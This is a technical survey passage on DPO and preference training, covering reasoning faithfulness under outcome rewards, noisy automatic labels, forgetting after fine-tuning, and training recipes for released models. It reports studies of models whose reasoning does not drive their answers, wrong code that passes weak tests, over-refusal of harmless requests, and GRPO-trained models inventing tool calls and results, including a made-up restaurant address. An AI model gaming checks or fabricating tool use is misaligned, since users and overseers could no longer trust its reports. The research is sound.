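Most DPO experiments on mathematics label a response by its final answer without checking the steps. The closest study of how this affects reasoning, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning, not DPO. It trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with rule-based scoring and measured two properties of the model's reasoning before and after training.

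The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and make the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability that it gives its original answer at that point, and $p_T$ the probability after the full reasoning, then

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

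JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, and $\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$ is a yes-or-no outcome in which "yes" has probability $p$. If the original answer has a probability of 10% through the first half of the reasoning and 95% afterward, the CIR is about 0.22 with natural logarithms. If the probability starts at 90% and ends at 95%, the CIR is below 0.005, because the answer was already likely before the model wrote any reasoning.

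Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. A program deletes the answer from the text, and GPT-4o-mini then predicts it twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still point to one answer.

Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In a matrix transformation puzzle, for example, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to vague plans with no intermediate matrices. Accuracy gains did not correlate significantly with CIR gains, but they did with SR gains, mainly because SR rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

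A control experiment supports the view that the reasoning on many of these tasks did not contribute to the answers. Yu and colleagues retrained the model and made it answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. CIR and SR therefore predict fairly well where reasoning helps.

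They found two remedies. One is a little SFT before reinforcement learning, on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. They tested this on eight tasks where both measures had been near zero:

| Example solutions for SFT | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

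Accuracy also rose, from around 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward, which improved the reasoning and left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed such repetitions.

### How far the result applies to DPO

Rewarding correct answers should plausibly improve reasoning too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified version of GRPO. Let $a$ be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $b$ the same probability for unsound reasoning. If $a>b$ and the groups are large, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. For example, if 30%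 of responses have sound reasoning, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, the average advantage is about +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for unsound reasoning.

The same reasoning works for DPO pairs. With those numbers, 66% of correct responses contain sound reasoning, compared with 5% of incorrect ones. If a developer pairs a random correct response with a random incorrect one:

| Sound reasoning in | Share of pairs |
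|---|---|
| The chosen response only | 63% |
| Neither response | 32% |
| Both responses | 3% |
| The rejected response only | 2% |

On balance, the pairs favour sound reasoning. But in nearly a third of them, both responses reason badly, and DPO trains the model to prefer the one that happened to reach a good outcome.

How much the labels reveal about the reasoning steps depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. If the model decides on its answer before it reasons, the quality of the reasoning has no effect on the result. Then $a$ equals $b$, correct and incorrect responses contain sound reasoning equally often, and the labels carry no information about the steps. This probably happened on the puzzles with low CIR. If so, the theorem and the audit are compatible, because the theorem's assumption holds on some tasks and fails on others.

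Wen and colleagues also report experimental evidence that training can improve reasoning. Earlier studies had found that an untrained model often catches up with its trained version on pass@k when $k$ is large, which suggests that training only makes existing solutions more likely. Wen and colleagues used a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On this measure, a trained 32B model stayed ahead of its untrained version at every $k$ up to 1,024. However, the reasoning was judged by an 8B language model. The researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand, but this is still weaker evidence than a proof in Lean.

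The general warning applies to DPO as directly as to reinforcement learning, because answer-only labels give both methods the same contrasts between successes and failures to learn from. The audit's numbers don't apply to DPO, however, because DPO weights the pairs differently, often uses stored responses and usually follows SFT, which was one of the remedies. The audit therefore doesn't show that DPO damages reasoning on about half of all tasks. Measuring CIR before and after an ordinary DPO run on mathematics would be more informative than further argument.

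### Majority votes in place of an answer key

Some labels come from a fixed procedure but still depend on a model's judgement. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with online DPO on problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem 32 times, and a program treats the most common final answer as correct. It labels responses with that answer as chosen and the rest as rejected. The program extracts and counts the answers exactly, but nothing verifies that the most common answer is right.

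More votes help only if the model is right more often than not. With two possible answers, the share of wrong labels is:

| Success rate of the model | 5 votes | 33 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 12% | 2% |
| 40% | 68% | 88% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues separate these two sources of error. Sampling noise shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows, but more votes don't correct a majority that is wrong in the long run. Their method makes smaller updates on problems where the vote is close. This addresses only the noise, because the method treats a large wrong majority the same as a large right one.

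On the 2025 AIME problems, a 1.5B model almost never found the right answer, and the accuracy of the labels stayed close to zero throughout training. The model's 32 answers still agreed more and more, until agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero. The run would have looked successful if consistency had been the only measure.

The method did much better where the majority vote was often right. A 3B model's accuracy on Math500 rose from 63.5% to 73.3%. These runs trained on the test questions, without the answers, so the scores show how well the model adapted to those questions. Much of the gain was in reliability. After training, for instance, Llama-3.2-3B solved about 90% of the Math500 problems that its majority vote had solved before training, plus some new ones.

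### Verified rules with unverified inputs

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built preference pairs for safety training from explicit rules. Llama-3.3-70B first fills in a form about each request and response. It gives the topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight rules turn the form into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response is better:

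1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

Z3 confirmed that no two rules give conflicting verdicts for the same form. Of the 5,120 possible forms, 476 match no rule, so the program gives them no label. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored form without rerunning the language model. Neither Z3 nor recomputing the label can check the form's entries, which a language model fills in.

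Lyu and Rahmani tested the entries about requests against the most common answer of six human raters on 200 prompts. The language model failed to produce a usable form for 8 prompts, all of them among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm. Counting those failures as errors, it agreed with the raters this often:

| Entry | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Fictional setting | 96% |
| Historical setting | 93% |
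| Asks for a specific method | 90% |
| Topic | 75% |
| Asked for learning or research | 75% |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | 73% |

The topic figure is probably too low, since the raters used four categories and the model used ten. The model's errors about instructions were all false positives. It marked 43 prompts as requesting instructions when the raters did not.

One such error can reverse a label. Suppose a student writing a history essay asks why a government banned a certain poison. Under the rules, a question on a sensitive topic should be answered if it has an educational purpose and doesn't ask for instructions. An answer therefore counts as helpful compliance and a refusal as unjustified, so the answer becomes the chosen response. If the form wrongly records a request for instructions, the same answer counts as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, and DPO trains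 the model to refuse. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often this happens or test the entries about responses.

They also asked Llama-3.3-70B for a verdict directly, without the form, which reversed 93 of 443 labels (21%). Neither set of labels is known to be correct, so this is a rate of disagreement, not error. The choice of labels affected how often the trained model refused harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Gemma-4-12B refused 40.5% of them after DPO on the rule-based labels and 45.6% after DPO on the direct verdicts. It refused about 85% of toxic requests in both cases.

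### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Even a checker with no language model in it can mark a wrong response as chosen. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 8, 5], [7] and [2, 9, 4]. This program passes all three:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
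    return best
```

Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with `best = 0`. It is wrong, because for [−4, −2] it returns 0. A second program starts correctly with `best = numbers[0]` but misspells a variable in its last line and crashes. If the tests contain no negative numbers, the checker passes the first program and fails the second, so DPO trains the policy to prefer `best = 0` to the correct first line. If a fully correct program is also in the group, it ties with the first program, so no pair trains the policy to prefer the correct program to the wrong one. Adding one test with only negative numbers would fix these labels.

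Such errors do the most damage on hard problems. If 5% of wrong programs pass the tests and the policy writes a correct program half the time, about 5% of the passing programs are wrong. If the policy writes a correct program only 5% of the time, about 49% of the passing programs are wrong. Fresh sampling doesn't correct this, since the same tests accept the same faulty programs in every round. If the faulty version is easier to write than the correct one, each round of training can make it more common while the measured pass rate goes up.

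## Measurements of other abilities and behaviour after training

A model trained on arithmetic pairs may get better at arithmetic and worse at answering in Thai. The arithmetic checker can't detect a decline in Thai, so researchers measure retention by running the same tests before and after training on abilities that the training didn't target, and recording the change in each.

### Losses behind a stable score

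Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after training. Its score is the same, but it may have lost 90 correct answers and gained 90 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts these losses and gains separately, because recalling one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

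Some of these changes are luck. A model that scores 80% on such a test probably knows about 733 answers and guesses the other 267, getting 67 of them right. If it guesses again after training, about 50 of those 67 will be wrong and about 50 others will be right, even though its knowledge is the same. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the chance losses:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{post}}\big)$$

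Here $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training, and $k$ is the number of options. In the example, the formula removes only 13 of the 90 losses, leaving 77. It assumes that a question the model guessed before training is no more likely than any other to go wrong afterwards, but a model will usually guess at the same hard questions both times. The correction therefore looks too small, and about 40 of the 90 losses would be real.

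Even a real drop in a test score may not mean that the model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in programming could answer a question about a president and then go on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract.

### CapTrack

Averaging over abilities hides even more than averaging over questions. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, combined 28 existing benchmarks into a suite that sorts abilities into three groups:

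- CAN covers what the model is able to do, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as refusing unsafe requests, and how long and complete its answers are.
- HOW covers execution, such as following instructions, calling tools and keeping to what was agreed earlier in a conversation.

"Direct Preference Optimization on Rule-Based Environments with Verifiable Outcomes" reports results for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, trained for legal or medical work. Each model was trained in three ways, with SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. The results are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as −10%. After legal training, the 80B Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, two benchmarks that many developers would check, but its multilingual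 score fell by 16.4%.

On average, SFT lowered scores by 12.7% and DPO by 2.4%. The two methods had used different amounts of data and different learning rates, so Thede and colleagues repeated the DPO runs with the sample count, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size matched to SFT. The loss was still only 2.7%. The gap varied a lot between abilities, as these legal-domain results show:

| Ability | Change after SFT | Change after DPO |
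|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Llama models | −8.2% | −1.2% |
| Multilingual tasks, worst model family | −29.4% | about −9% |
| Tool use, worst model family | −7.2% | −5.3% |
| Length of answers, worst model family | −39.3% | −6.7% |

A model can keep most of its other abilities because training taught it little. That doesn't explain the legal results for DPO, since the average gain on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, was 4.3% after DPO and 2.3% after SFT. It may explain part of the medical results, since SFT did better than DPO for all seven models on a test of classifying causal claims in medical abstracts.

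DPO after SFT also reversed some of the losses that SFT had caused. In the Llama models, SFT lowered instruction following by 13.5%, and DPO reduced that loss to 1.7%. Answer completeness was 14.1% below its original level after SFT and 4.8% above it after DPO. In Playpen, turn-level DPO restored instruction following that SFT had damaged.

These results are evidence about the DPO loss more than about automatic checkers. The legal pairs consist of answers to legal questions, and the medical pairs reflect judgements of correctness, clarity, empathy and safety. About 75,000 general pairs cover chat, reasoning and coding. A program could have labelled some of the reasoning and coding pairs, but Thede and colleagues don't say how they were labelled. The training was also not quite plain DPO, because the settings list an "RPO α" of 0.2, which in common training software adds a weak SFT term on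 the chosen response.

Three of the models were also trained with GRPO, using a learned reward model and only legal data. The average performance loss was around 4%, closer to DPO's than to SFT's, but the Llama model lost more than that in instruction following and output format.

Some of the measured changes may not be damage. One test gives the model a long text and cuts off the question at the end. Gemma models attempted an answer 54.9% less often after SFT, which the suite counts as forgetting. It could equally be an improvement, since the model had no question to answer. Thede and colleagues accept that changes in default behaviour can be good or bad depending on how the model is used.

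### Replay, data mixing and smaller updates

The usual way to reduce forgetting is replay, which mixes general examples into the specialised training data. Half of CapTrack's SFT data and about 60% of its preference pairs were general. When Thede and colleagues removed these general examples, some abilities worsened and others improved. Replay increased forgetting in some models, mostly in default behaviour and execution.

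Replacing the legal data with a sample from Tulu 3's general training data didn't reliably help either. The models then handled rephrased questions and followed output formats better, but they lost slightly more mathematical ability and refused fewer unsafe requests. Training on a narrow subject therefore doesn't fully explain the forgetting. The style and conduct taught by the examples probably matter as much as their topic.

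Replay can work well when it directly trains the ability at risk. In Meta's experiments, a round of chat training after mathematics training wiped out the mathematics gain, but training on both together kept nearly all of it. The combined training included a reward for correct mathematics, whereas CapTrack's general data was not specifically related to many of the abilities in the suite.

Limiting the size of the update is a cruder method, because it can reduce learning along with forgetting. Thede and colleagues averaged the weights of trained and original models, and separately restricted training to small LoRA updates. In both cases, the settings that forgot less also learned less of the legal task. Li found the same tradeoff when scaling down the weight change in the dialogue games. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

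### Distance from the starting model

A more ambitious idea is that forgetting depends mainly on how far the policy moves on the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure this distance with the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

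This is the forward KL, which is averaged over the starting model's responses. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is averaged over the trained model's responses, like the penalty in the RLHF objective. Neither requires data from old tasks, so a developer can track either one during training without knowing which abilities are at risk.

Many different policies can solve a new task equally well, and some are much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions. The starting model writes the first 15% of the time, the second 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Two trained policies both succeed 90% of the time:

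| | First solution | Second solution | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that keeps the proportions | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Policy that switches to the second solution | 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.93 | 2.33 |

Reinforcement learning on fresh samples tends to preserve the relative proportions of the model's correct solutions, because it reweights what the model already writes. SFT imitates whatever solutions the dataset contains, which may be ones the model rarely writes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. They show that sampling from a policy and keeping only the successes gives the always-successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the original. Under some conditions, policy gradient training converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent.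 They call this principle RL's Razor.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO without a KL penalty, and then tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks barely changed under GRPO but fell under SFT, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

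In a smaller experiment, training could run to the end. A small network learned to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then trained further on digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Forward KL on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

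The best evidence for a causal link comes from an experiment that chose the labels for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the starting network's own predictions, and a network trained on these with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. In this experiment, the algorithm affected the results only by changing the distribution the network learned.

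*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes a small mismatch between the theory and the data. The theorem concerns reverse KL, but forward KL is the better predictor. The paper gives a forward-KL version of the theorem for policies with equal success rates. In the table above, both directions of KL favour the same policy.

### What this predicts for DPO

Fresh sampling is not the only difference between GRPO and SFT, because GRPO also learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two factors on the chemistry task:

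| Responses | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, from the current policy | 1–0 Reinforce: small KL, little forgetting | GRPO: small KL, little forgetting |
| Stored, from other sources | SFT: larger KL, more forgetting | SimPO: larger KL, more forgetting |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, and here its rejected responses came from an external model. It behaved like SFT, so learning from failures was not enough to protect the model. SimPO is the closest method to offline DPO in the experiment, but the comparison is imperfect because DPO measures every change against a reference model and often trains on the policy's own responses.

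Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, examined how fresh the responses have to be. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one checkable task at a time and tested them on the others, together with mathematics and two sets of safety prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the changes in percentage points were:

| Trained task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
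|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss indicates a small gain. The SFT solutions came from a 70B model. Removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

SFT on the model's own correct responses still caused severe forgetting when the starting model wrote them all in advance. When the current model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, there was little or no forgetting, and performance on the trained skill matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT.

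If this carries over to DPO, offline pairs made once from the policy's own responses would give limited protection, and pairs from other models would give even less. Semi-online DPO should do much better because it refreshes the responses far more often than once per pass through the data. These predictions are extrapolated from SFT, since neither Shenfeld's team nor Chen's trained with DPO. The DPO loss could change the result in either direction. Its gradient shrinks as the policy separates the chosen and rejected responses, which limits how far the policy moves, but the loss can also shift probability to responses outside the data.

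The KL account also has exceptions. Chen and colleagues found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their setting. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after SFT and after reinforcement learning in released reasoning models, although those models differ in many other ways. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines whether retention is more closely related to the survival of internal circuits than to output KL. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the starting model's circuits than SFT did.

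### Small corrections and a different loss

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, tested DPO directly, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct them with as few changes as possible. In one problem, the model counts the rectangles in a 4 × 4 array of dots. It chooses two lines out of five in each direction and gets 100, where the correction chooses two out of four and gets 36. A program kept only corrections that reached the right answer, and discarded any that rewrote too much:

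$$R=1-\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(y^-,y^+)|}{|y^+|}\le 0.6$$

LCS is the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This left about 4,000 pairs, with the correction as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

SFT on the corrections still damaged instruction following, even though the text was close to the model's own. To find out why DPO didn't, Lin and Han gave SFT part of DPO's loss. Their Reward-SFT uses only the chosen response and minimises

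$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)\big),\qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The gradient contains the factor $1-\sigma(r_\theta)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the response becomes more likely. On a 500-token solution with $\beta=0.1$, a gain of 0.06 nats per token brings $r_\theta$ to 3 and the factor to 0.05. Lin and Han call the factor an "elastic tether", which is slightly misleading because the factor weakens updates away from the reference model but never moves the policy back toward it. Reward-SFT retained instruction following about as well as DPO, so the rejected responses did not account for the retention.

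Lin and Han tuned the baselines, but their SFT runs on Qwen3-8B used a learning rate five times that of their own method, which weakens the comparison. Chen and colleagues had found that a lower rate reduces SFT's forgetting but also how much the model learns, so some of SFT's damage may come from the higher rate.

Lin and Han also argue that ranking two responses is the wrong goal when answers are simply right or wrong, because the margin can grow without any gain for the chosen response. In their DPO run, the rejected responses lost a lot of probability late in training and the chosen ones stopped gaining. Their alternative treats each response as a separate yes-or-no classification:

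$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-\delta\big)-\log\sigma\big(\delta-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

The threshold $\delta$ is either zero or a running average of the chosen and rejected rewards. They call the version with zero SPoT-BCE and the one with the running average SPoT-BCO. The scores for Qwen3-8B are:

| Training | Mathematics, six tests | Science (GPQA) | Connect Four | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
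| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT on Gemini's own solutions | 41.0 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 79.6 |
| SFT on the model's correct solutions | 47.3 | 49.1 | 3.1 | 81.5 |
| SFT on the corrections | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| SPoT-BCE | 51.5 | 49.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| SPoT-BCO | 52.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

The model trained with DPO retained its instruction following and science knowledge, but its average in mathematics rose by only 0.1 points. It gained 2.4 points on Math500 and 2.9 on Minerva but lost 4 on AMC23, a much smaller test that counts equally in the average. DPO probably did improve the model's mathematics a little, though SPoT-BCO improved it more, with gains of 4.6 points on Math500 and 6.2 on a set of olympiad problems.

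The result for Connect Four is harder to interpret. The model sees a board and must list every winning move, and a game engine checks the answer. None of the methods trained the model on this game, yet DPO nearly tripled the score without improving mathematics much. Reward-SFT raised the score even more but made the model worse at mathematics. These gains may reflect a change in how the model formats its answers more than better reasoning.

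Classification may not be the reason for SPoT's advantage over DPO. If the two rewards in a pair average exactly $\delta$, which the running average is meant to make roughly true, the gradient of SPoT-BCO is the DPO gradient with the factor $\sigma(-m/2)$ in place of $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the DPO margin. It has the same direction but shrinks more slowly as the margin grows, and at a margin of 5 it is about 11 times as large. For such a pair, SPoT-BCO does no more than DPO to keep the chosen response from losing probability. SPoT-BCE, which fixes the threshold at zero, does discourage that loss, yet it scored about the same as SPoT-BCO in mathematics. A DPO run with a smaller $\beta$ or more passes through the data would help show whether ranking is the problem.

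Adding an SFT term to DPO helped on school word problems, but in a separate comparison the combination scored 81.5 on IFEval, below the untrained model, whereas SPoT scored 84.1. CapTrack's preference training preserved existing abilities well with what appears to be a weaker SFT term, so the term's weight may matter.

GRPO on 4,000 problems from the same source improved the model's mathematics much more than DPO did. It raised the 2024 AIME score from 22.0 to 36.3, whereas DPO left it unchanged. But the IFEval score fell to 81.2 and the Connect Four score to 7.7. Both were lower than after DPO, even though GRPO trains on fresh samples and DPO on stored pairs. This doesn't refute RL's Razor, because GRPO trained for ten passes and may have moved the model much further from its starting point. But developers can't assume that GRPO causes less forgetting than DPO at the settings they would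 use for each in practice.

Lin and Han's disagreement with Shenfeld's team is narrower than they present it. They describe their findings as a challenge to the claim that KL fails to prevent forgetting, which they attribute to both Chen's and Shenfeld's teams. But Shenfeld and colleagues argue that small KL is what prevents forgetting, and that fresh sampling can keep it small without an explicit penalty. Lin and Han add a second way to limit how far the model moves, which is to use a loss whose gradient fades.

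### Refusals and invented tool calls

Tests of knowledge and instruction following can miss other changes in behaviour. In CapTrack, DPO reduced refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% in the Llama models and 1.1% in the Qwen models, relative to the starting level. The training pairs came from legal and general data with judged answers, so these figures don't directly apply to pairs labelled by a checker. Chen and colleagues tested models on two safety sets after training on checkable tasks, but the averages above combine those results with knowledge and mathematics scores, which could hide a fall in refusals. CapTrack does not measure sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong.

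Honesty about tools has been studied more closely. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models to do things that required a tool they did not have. They ran two tests of 296 requests each. One provided no tools, and the other provided only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. An honest model should admit that it can't help. When asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool that didn't exist, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

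Training the model to reason and call tools with GRPO made this much worse, even as its performance on real tool tasks improved. The reward in the table measures that performance on new synthetic tasks, and the other columns give the percentage of responses with an invented tool or result:

| Model | No tools available | Only an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
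| GRPO without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

After GRPO with reasoning, the IFEval score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and the score on a separate test of multi-turn tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5, so an ordinary retention suite would have suggested little harm. GRPO on school mathematics also increased invented tool calls, although the training data contained no tools. Training on the model's own fresh samples did not prevent this increase. Reasoning versions of other models also invented more calls than their ordinary versions, though often at much lower rates than the GRPO-trained model. For Kimi-K2, the rate when no tools were available was 1.0% for the ordinary version and 4.4% for the reasoning version.

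Yin and colleagues tried to repair the model with DPO, using two kinds of preference pairs. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response was to acknowledge this, and the rejected one was to invent a call and its result. When the tool was present, the chosen response was to call it correctly, and the rejected one was to decline to act. With only the first kind of pair, a model could satisfy every pair by always refusing.

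The DPO repair removed about 62% of the increase in invented calls but lost about 48% of the gain in reward. For comparison, sending a random 52% of requests to the GRPO model and the rest to the original model would give the same reward of 0.34, with invention rates of about 64% and 78%. The rates after DPO were 56% and 71%, so it did better than a partial return to the original model, but only by 7 or 8 percentage points.

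A rule-based checker could handle part of this task by comparing the name of a called tool with the list of available ones, but it would miss a response that invents the answer without calling a tool. Yin and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge the test responses and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

They conclude that reducing invented tool calls unavoidably makes the model less useful. One DPO experiment on one 7B model can't establish that. The model was trained on the preference pairs after GRPO had already taught it to invent calls, and the drop in reward could come from too much caution, from forgetting how to use the tools, or from both. Counting how often the repaired model declined to use an available tool would help separate these explanations.

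## Reports from the training of released models

Companies and institutes that release a model often publish its training stages in order, with its scores after each one. These reports show that a recipe worked at a scale few researchers can afford. They seldom show what DPO contributed, because the same stage also introduces new preference pairs and new models to generate the responses in them.

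The stages also affect each other. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) looks back on the training of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). One version of the SFT model scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after it, so a developer who chose between them by their SFT scores would have kept the wrong one.

### Recipes from 2024

*Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 Interconnects interview between Lambert and his former Ai2 colleague, covers the main recipes since 2022. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, without online reinforcement learning. In each round it trained a reward model, sampled several responses to every prompt, kept the best for SFT and then ran DPO. The best models from one round generated data for the next, which resembles semi-online training with very few refreshes.

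Ai2 trained Tulu 3 in three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to Geng and Lambert, a pool of 22 models wrote the responses for the DPO stage, and GPT-4o judged them. The highest-rated response became the chosen one, and a lower-rated response became the rejected one. Ai2 used exact checkers only in the last stage, so Tulu 3 is weak evidence about DPO on pairs labeled by such checkers.

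Alibaba built DPO pairs for Qwen2.5 from responses that passed and failed automated checks. It ran code, compared answers with known solutions and tested whether responses followed instructions. A later GRPO stage used a reward model for qualities that are harder to check. Microsoft also used answer checks to build single-token DPO pairs for Phi-4.

### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

Olmo 3 is the most informative case because Ai2 released the data and intermediate models and ran several ablations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in two main versions: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

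The DPO stage used delta learning, named for the difference in quality between two responses. For each of the 200,000 prompts in Think's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. No checker or judge compared them. The method assumes that the larger model usually answers better, and that the difference in quality matters more than how good the chosen response is.

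In an example from Geng and Lambert, an 8B model from the Tulu 3 family scored 76.0% on school word problems. SFT on responses from a 3B Llama model, which itself scored 75.7%, lowered the 8B model's score to 70.3%. SFT instead on responses from a 1B model that scored 44.4% lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO with the 3B model's responses as chosen and the 1B model's as rejected raised it to 81.5%, higher than the score of either model that wrote the data.

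How often does model size give the right label? Ettinger and colleagues tested both Qwen models on the benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, the larger one scored 80.3% and the smaller one 11.2%. On IFEval they scored 87.4% and 62.3%. If their errors were independent, pairs on such tasks would divide roughly like this:

| Result of the two responses | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one is right | 71% | 33% |
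| Both are right | 9% | 54% |
| Both are wrong | 17% | 5% |
| Only the rejected one is right | 2% | 8% |

An exact checker would discard the ties and reverse the labels in the last row. It would therefore change little on hard mathematics and a lot on instructions with testable constraints. The ties may still be useful if the larger model reasons better even when both answers are right.

### What the rejected responses added

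In one ablation, Ettinger and colleagues further trained a 7B Think model with SFT on the chosen responses alone. Its scores fell on all ten tests, and its average dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised the average to 72.9. They suspect that the model had already learned from better examples during its first round of SFT. That is possible, but Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, outscored the 7B model on all ten tests, so the chosen responses were not simply less accurate than the model's own.

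The ablation added the rejected responses and also changed the loss. Lin and Han found that SFT does much less damage when its gradient fades as DPO's does, so an SFT run with a fading gradient would have helped separate the two effects.

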